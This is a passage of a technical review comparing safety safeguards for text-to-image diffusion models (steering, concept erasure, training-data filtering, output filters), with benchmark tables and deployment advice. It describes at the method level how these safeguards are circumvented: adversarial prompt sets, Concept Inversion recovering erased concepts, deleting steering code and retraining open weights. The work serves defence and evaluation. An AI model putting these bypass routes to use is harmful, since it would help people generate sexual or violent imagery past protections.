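5. The share of prompts that produce at least one harmful image in 1, 10 and 50 tries, from actual runs with new seeds.
6. At least one adaptive attack that rewards harmful pictures as well as evasion. The testers should show that it works on the unprotected model, and that it does at least as well as replaying the fixed lists. If success is still climbing when the budget runs out, the final figure is only a lower bound.
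7. Labels from a judge that took no part in the steering, human labels for a sample, and a separate count of ruined images, so that a broken model can't pass as a safe one.
8. The names of the people who ran the attacks and their connection to the safeguard. They can publish the outcome for every prompt without publishing new prompts that work, which should go privately to whoever can fix the problem.
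9. The date and the exact version tested, with a fresh run whenever the model, the sampler or the safeguard changes.

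## Choosing between steering, concept erasure and filters

A steering safeguard that lets through one harmful image in forty may be good enough if a filter then checks its output, but may be a poor choice if changing the model's weights would work better. Concept erasure is similar to steering, because the best-known erasure method trains a model to imitate negative guidance.

### How erasure changes the weights

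That method is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), from 2023. It starts with two copies of the generator, freezes one and trains the other. Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, give the target for the trained copy, where h is the text that names the harm:

ε_new(h) ← ε(∅) − η·[ε(h) − ε(∅)]

The frozen copy computes the right-hand side, which is a blank-prompt prediction pushed away from the harm with strength η. After training, the new model makes this prediction whenever the prompt is h, so it needs no safety code during sampling.

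Classifier-free guidance (CFG) then amplifies the effect. If the blank-prompt prediction hasn't changed, putting the new prediction into the CFG formula gives ε(∅) − s·η·[ε(h) − ε(∅)]. With s = 7.5 and η = 1, a prompt that used to pull the image towards nudity with strength 7.5 now pushes it away with the same strength.

A blank prompt doesn't specify what the model should draw instead. Kim, Cha and colleagues argue that moving "nudity" towards a blank prompt also disturbs related concepts such as "person". Their method, PAIR, replaces the blank prompt with a safe counterpart. They generate nude images, use an image editor to clothe the people in them, and train on 1,000 such pairs. On prompts from Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a vision-language judge flagged 2.7% of PAIR's images, 8.0% of ESD's and 51% of the unprotected model's. On Ring-A-Bell, the rates were 20% for PAIR and 67% for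 ESD.

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) skips the training. Inside cross-attention, a matrix W₀ turns each word's embedding into the keys and values that the image regions use. UCE looks for a new matrix W that treats each harmful term h like a harmless replacement a, and treats each term k on a list of things to keep as before. It minimises:

Σ ‖W·h − W₀·a‖² + Σ ‖W·k − W₀·k‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution, so UCE can edit the model in one calculation. But UCE redirects only the terms on its list, and other embeddings may still produce the same picture.

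RECE therefore repeats the edit. After each round, it computes an embedding that still brings the concept back, then erases that too. In Kil and colleagues' tests with Ring-A-Bell prompts, NudeNet flagged far fewer images from RECE than from UCE. But so many of RECE's images had collapsed that only 54% were acceptable, compared with 47% for UCE.

Papers often group UCE and RECE with steering methods as "training-free". The label is accurate but can mislead builders, because both methods permanently change the model.

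### Steering and erasure in the same tables

The fairest comparisons come from two papers that each put recent steering and older erasure in one table, and they seem to disagree.

Kil and colleagues' table includes SDD, a 2023 method that fine-tunes the model to treat harmful text like a blank prompt. Each cell below gives the share of images that Qwen3-VL rated "safe" or "partial" (higher is better), then the share that NudeNet flagged (lower is better). FID compares harmless pictures with those from the unprotected model.

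| Method | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD (erasure) | 85.9%, 45.1% | 78.5%, 35.4% | 71.1%, 64.6% | 4.91 |
| RECE (erasure) | 90.1%, 13.4% | 54.4%, 11.4% | 79.4%, 55.3% | 10.33 |
| SDD (erasure) | 90.8%, 29.6% | 88.6%, 25.3% | 81.3%, 56.1% | 4.73 |
| SAFREE with ASCG (steering) | 91.5%, 15.5% | 87.3%, 10.1% | 79.9%, 24.9% | 12.28 |

SDD and the steering combination are nearly tied by Qwen3-VL's labels, differing by one image on each of the two smaller sets and by 14 images out of 1,000 on MMA-Diffusion. SDD also changes harmless pictures much less. On this evidence, SDD, a three-year-old erasure method, is at least as good a choice as the two steering methods running together.

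*Decoupled Safety Control* reports much lower attack success rates (ASR) for steering than for concept erasure. SAFREE, a steering method, has an ASR of 0.025 on Ring-A-Bell, 0.137 on UnlearnDiffAtk and 0.167 on MMA-Diffusion when combined with the paper's add-on. On the same three attacks, the erasure methods have ASRs of 0.456, 0.422 and 0.628 (ESD) and 0.177, 0.284 and 0.651 (RECE).

Most of the disagreement comes from how the images are judged. *Decoupled Safety Control* uses NudeNet, and steering also does better under NudeNet in Kil and colleagues' results, where it flags about twice as many images from SDD as from the combination. The *Decoupled Safety Control* table omits SDD, but including it would probably not have changed which method scored best.

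It's less clear which judge is right. On MMA-Diffusion, Qwen3-VL found at least partial nudity in 43% of SDD's images and 39% of the steering combination's. NudeNet flagged more of SDD's images (56%) but fewer of the steering combination's (25%), so different thresholds for exposure can't fully explain the disagreement. Resolving it would require human labels for the same images.

The papers also differ on how much RECE harms image quality. In *Decoupled Safety Control*, RECE worsens FID from 25.0 to 33.9. That looks like an outlier, because Na and colleagues found no loss (23.15, against 23.22 for the unprotected model), and neither did Kim, Cha and colleagues (17.52 against 17.56). In Na and colleagues' table, the erasure method DUO hardly affects images generated from harmless captions, with an FID of 23.27 against 23.22 for the unprotected model and a CLIP score of 31.90 against 31.96.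 Their steering method, Safe Text Embedding Guidance (STG), has a better FID but a lower CLIP score of 31.14.

### The strongest erasure results of 2026

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *OPSD-Erase* that concept-erasure methods like the older baselines ESD, SDD and RECE train on the wrong half-finished images (latents). Many of these methods use latents from the original model's runs, or none at all. Once the weights change, sampling follows a different path and reaches latents that the training never covered.

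Their method trains on the path that the edited model actually takes:

1. Start from noise and run the current edited model with a harmful prompt, storing the latent at each step.
2. At each stored latent, compute the step the edited model takes for the harmful prompt.
3. At the same latent, compute the step that a frozen copy of the original takes for a safe version of the prompt.
4. Adjust the edited model to reduce the squared difference between the two steps, then run it again.

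Training also includes harmless prompts, for which the edited model has to match the original. Each run uses only 10 sampling steps to save time, but because the runs are repeated, this method still takes more compute than simpler fine-tuning.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, NudeNet flagged none of the images generated from Ring-A-Bell or UnlearnDiffAtk prompts, 0.6% of those from MMA-Diffusion and 2.0% of those from P4D. The paper's table covers these four prompt sets and I2P, and the method had the lowest rate on three of the five and tied for lowest on P4D. Its FID was 27.23, compared with 27.18 for the unprotected model.

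The same table lists Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) at 64% on MMA-Diffusion and SAFREE at 45%, but it's a weak comparison with steering because it includes none of the newer steering methods and some baseline figures follow an earlier paper's protocol. At least one baseline figure looks wrong. ESD is listed at 77% on UnlearnDiffAtk, well above the unprotected model's 58%, whereas it clearly reduced nudity on that set in both papers discussed above.

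The results for Z-Image, from 2025, are more useful. They include Differential Vector Erasure, which is a steering method despite its name. The table shows the share of images that NudeNet flagged, and the GenEval score on harmless prompts.

| Method on Z-Image | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 10.6% | 42.3% | 46.4% | 41.8% | 17.6% | 61.2 |
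| Differential Vector Erasure (steering) | 1.5% | 0.9% | 7.3% | 7.6% | 2.1% | 53.6 |
| ESD-style fine-tuning | 1.8% | 0.5% | 4.0% | 19.0% | 3.5% | 54.1 |
| OPSD-Erase | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 2.8% | 59.1 |

OPSD-Erase outperforms the steering method on four of the five prompt sets and loses less ability on harmless prompts. However, its developers ran the comparison. Other researchers also designed most of these adversarial prompts to work on Stable Diffusion, so they are probably an easy test for Z-Image.

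Zheng and colleagues also erased all seven I2P categories at once. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of images flagged by Q16 fell from 35.6% to 4.0%, compared with 8.8% for SAFREE and 20.8% for SLD. On Z-Image, the share fell from 12.2% to 4.1%. ESD-style fine-tuning lowered it further, to 1.3%, but also reduced the model's GenEval score from 61 to 14.

### What erasure damages and what comes back

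FID on everyday captions can miss a lot of damage. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) tested six erasure methods, including ESD, UCE and RECE, on 79 everyday objects. It combined each object with sizes, colours and materials to get 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car". It generated four images for each prompt and used CLIP and three vision-language models to check what the images showed.

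After erasure, the target object still appeared in roughly 23% to 35% of the images generated from prompts for it or a variant of it, compared with about 92% before. Erasing "bird" stopped the edited models from drawing "a bird", for example, but they still drew "a red bird".

Erasure also made models worse at drawing other objects. About 92% of the images that should have shown these objects did so before erasure, compared with between 53% and 68% afterwards. Objects similar to the erased one were affected most. For example, models could no longer draw a blue chair after "blue couch" was erased. Yet in Na and colleagues' table, ESD, UCE and RECE leave FID almost unchanged when they remove nudity. The difference may be partly because a couch is similar to many other household objects, and partly because rare damage hardly affects FID.

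Erasing a broad category had little effect on its members. After Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle", more than 90% of the images for prompts about cars, buses and other vehicles still showed a vehicle, whichever method they used. In their results table, the rates are above 80% for every method in seven of 11 categories, although they write six in one place and eight in another. To enforce a policy against violence, someone therefore has to list stabbings, shootings and beatings separately instead of erasing only the word "violence". In the benchmark, erasing such variants one after another worked better than erasing them all at once.

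Erasure can also move attributes to the wrong object. When a prompt asked for a blue couch and a potted plant, a model with "couch" erased often made the plant blue. Across all such prompts, the share of images with a misplaced attribute rose from about 35% to between 52% and 62% after erasure.

It is unclear how far these results apply to nudity or gore, which the benchmark doesn't cover. Zheng and colleagues suggest that unsafe concepts are rarer in training data than everyday objects and may be easier to remove. But their own method also did well on everyday objects. When they replaced "cat" with "dog" in Z-Image, only 0.5% of the images from reworded English and Chinese prompts still showed a cat. Incomplete erasure may therefore be partly due to the older methods.

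Steering away from a word could have some of the same side effects, though Saha and colleagues didn't test it. Its clear advantage is that it can be gated, so a harmless request that doesn't trigger the gate is unaffected. An erased model has no gate, so any damage affects every user.

### Who controls the safeguard

A service operator can change a steering safeguard in minutes, for example by adding a name to its list or lowering its strength if it ruins breastfeeding pictures.

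Erasure takes longer to update, but developers can add new erasures without redoing the earlier ones. Zheng and colleagues applied ten erasures to Z-Image in sequence. After the last one, all ten objects were missing from the images that should have shown them, and the GenEval score was 61.6, about the same as before the first erasure. Each update was still a training run that produced a new model, and a developer can't update copies already downloaded.

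Once a model is public, the argument reverses, because users can delete the steering code. Zheng and colleagues therefore change the weights instead, but they assume that the attacker never alters them again. They exclude further training because they acknowledge that it could in principle restore erased concepts.

This is a big exclusion, since many people who use open models have a reason to undo the erasure. Zheng and colleagues cite a count of 40.6 million images on Civitai, a site for sharing open image models. In that count, the share flagged as not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Much of that may be lawful adult material, but most erasure methods try to remove such material too. Most users couldn't retrain a model themselves, but that makes little difference because only one person needs to do it and upload the result.

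An attacker may not need to retrain the model to recover an erased concept. Na and colleagues used an attack called Concept Inversion, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns an embedding for a made-up word that brings the harmful concept back. Zheng and colleagues tested only text prompts, and they say starting images, editing tools or control modules might recover the concepts they erased.

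Erasure protects a released model only if the developer does it before the first release. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Z-Image were already public when researchers erased concepts from them, so anyone can still use the originals. OPSD-Erase and PAIR both train small add-on matrices, so the developer also has to merge these into the main weights, as with *SafeDiffusion-R1*.

### Whether to remove the harmful training data

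A developer who is still training a model can also leave harmful images out of the data. Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all of them. SLD relies on what the model has learned about harmful images, so they expect a model that had never seen any to be worse at steering away from them. They still want developers to curate heavily skewed data, such as the pictures that made their test model associate Japan with nudity.

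"Safe Latent Diffusion" reports tests of SLD on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developer had filtered sexual images from the training data. Combining SLD with filtering reduced inappropriate images more than either measure did alone, so the filtered model evidently retained enough knowledge of such content for SLD to work. The test isn't clean, because the model's text encoder was trained on unfiltered data and may have supplied that knowledge.

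The argument is also weaker than it was in 2022. SLD has to get its steering direction from the generator, but newer safeguards can get one from NudeNet, CLIP or a vision-language model. A generator trained without gore can still run alongside a detector trained to recognize it. If people can download the model, anyone who deletes the steering code can also use the knowledge that was kept for steering.

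Filtering isn't permanent either, since further training can teach the model what the developer left out. It also can't prevent harmful images that combine concepts that are acceptable separately. A model that can draw children and can draw adult nudity may be able to combine them, even if no training image did.

### Using them together

Na and colleagues tested steering on top of erasure with DUO, which generates matching pairs of unsafe and safe images and trains the model to prefer the safe ones. DUO was the best of the existing methods on nudity but did less well on violence, probably because violence takes too many forms for the training pairs to cover. They then ran several steering methods on the DUO model, using violent prompts and Concept Inversion. STG gave the best results, so it seems to catch some of what DUO's training missed.

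The choice of steering signal matters more on an erased model. If ESD has worked exactly as intended, the new model's ε(h) − ε(∅) equals −η times the original difference, so it points the opposite way. SLD subtracts this difference to move the image away from the harm, so on the erased model it would push the image back towards the harm. This is a deduction from the two formulas, and the problem should matter less when the steering text differs from the erased text. A builder can avoid the problem by steering with a separate classifier, as STG does, or at least check for it by comparing harmful output with steering on and off.

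A filter on finished images is the natural last layer. If a service receives 1,000 prompts like those in MMA-Diffusion, unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 would produce about 962 harmful images, according to *Decoupled Safety Control*. A filter that catches 90% of harmful images would block 866 of these and miss 96. With SAFREE and the add-on, the model would produce about 167 harmful images, and the filter would block 150 and miss 17. Steering would therefore reduce both the number of harmful images missed and the number blocked by more than 80%.

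This calculation assumes that the filter judges steered images as accurately as unsteered ones, which may not be true because the harmful images that remain after steering are often borderline. The two layers should also use different detectors, since a filter that shared the steering detector would miss the same harmful images that the detector missed during steering.

### Three cases

For a hosted service that adults use, steering and a filter on finished images make sense as the main safeguards, because the operator controls the software, can change the policy quickly and can study failures in its own logs. A prompt check can refuse the most obviously prohibited requests before they use much computing time. Erasure is worth adding for harms the service will never allow, if tests on related harmless prompts show little damage. It also gives some protection if somebody turns off the steering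 by mistake. The service should tell users what it suppresses, as Schramowski and colleagues advise.

A developer who plans to release a model should put most of the safety effort into the training data and the weights, and finish that work before release. The developer can still include steering code for people who want it, such as a school that runs the model itself. But when deciding whether to release the model, the developer should assume that someone will undo the erasure. If the developer couldn't accept the model being used without any safeguard, hosting it is safer than releasing it.

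A service for children has the least reason to trade safety for image quality. Schramowski and colleagues recommend SLD's strongest setting plus a filter on finished images, and the filter is still needed with newer methods. In Kil and colleagues' Ring-A-Bell results, about 42% of the images still showed partial or full nudity, both with SDD and with SAFREE plus ASCG. Few children would write prompts like Ring-A-Bell's, but an older sibling might. The service should therefore run all the layers on a hosted model trained on filtered data, and set the final filter to block partial nudity as well. That setting will also block some pictures of swimmers and wrestlers, which is acceptable here.
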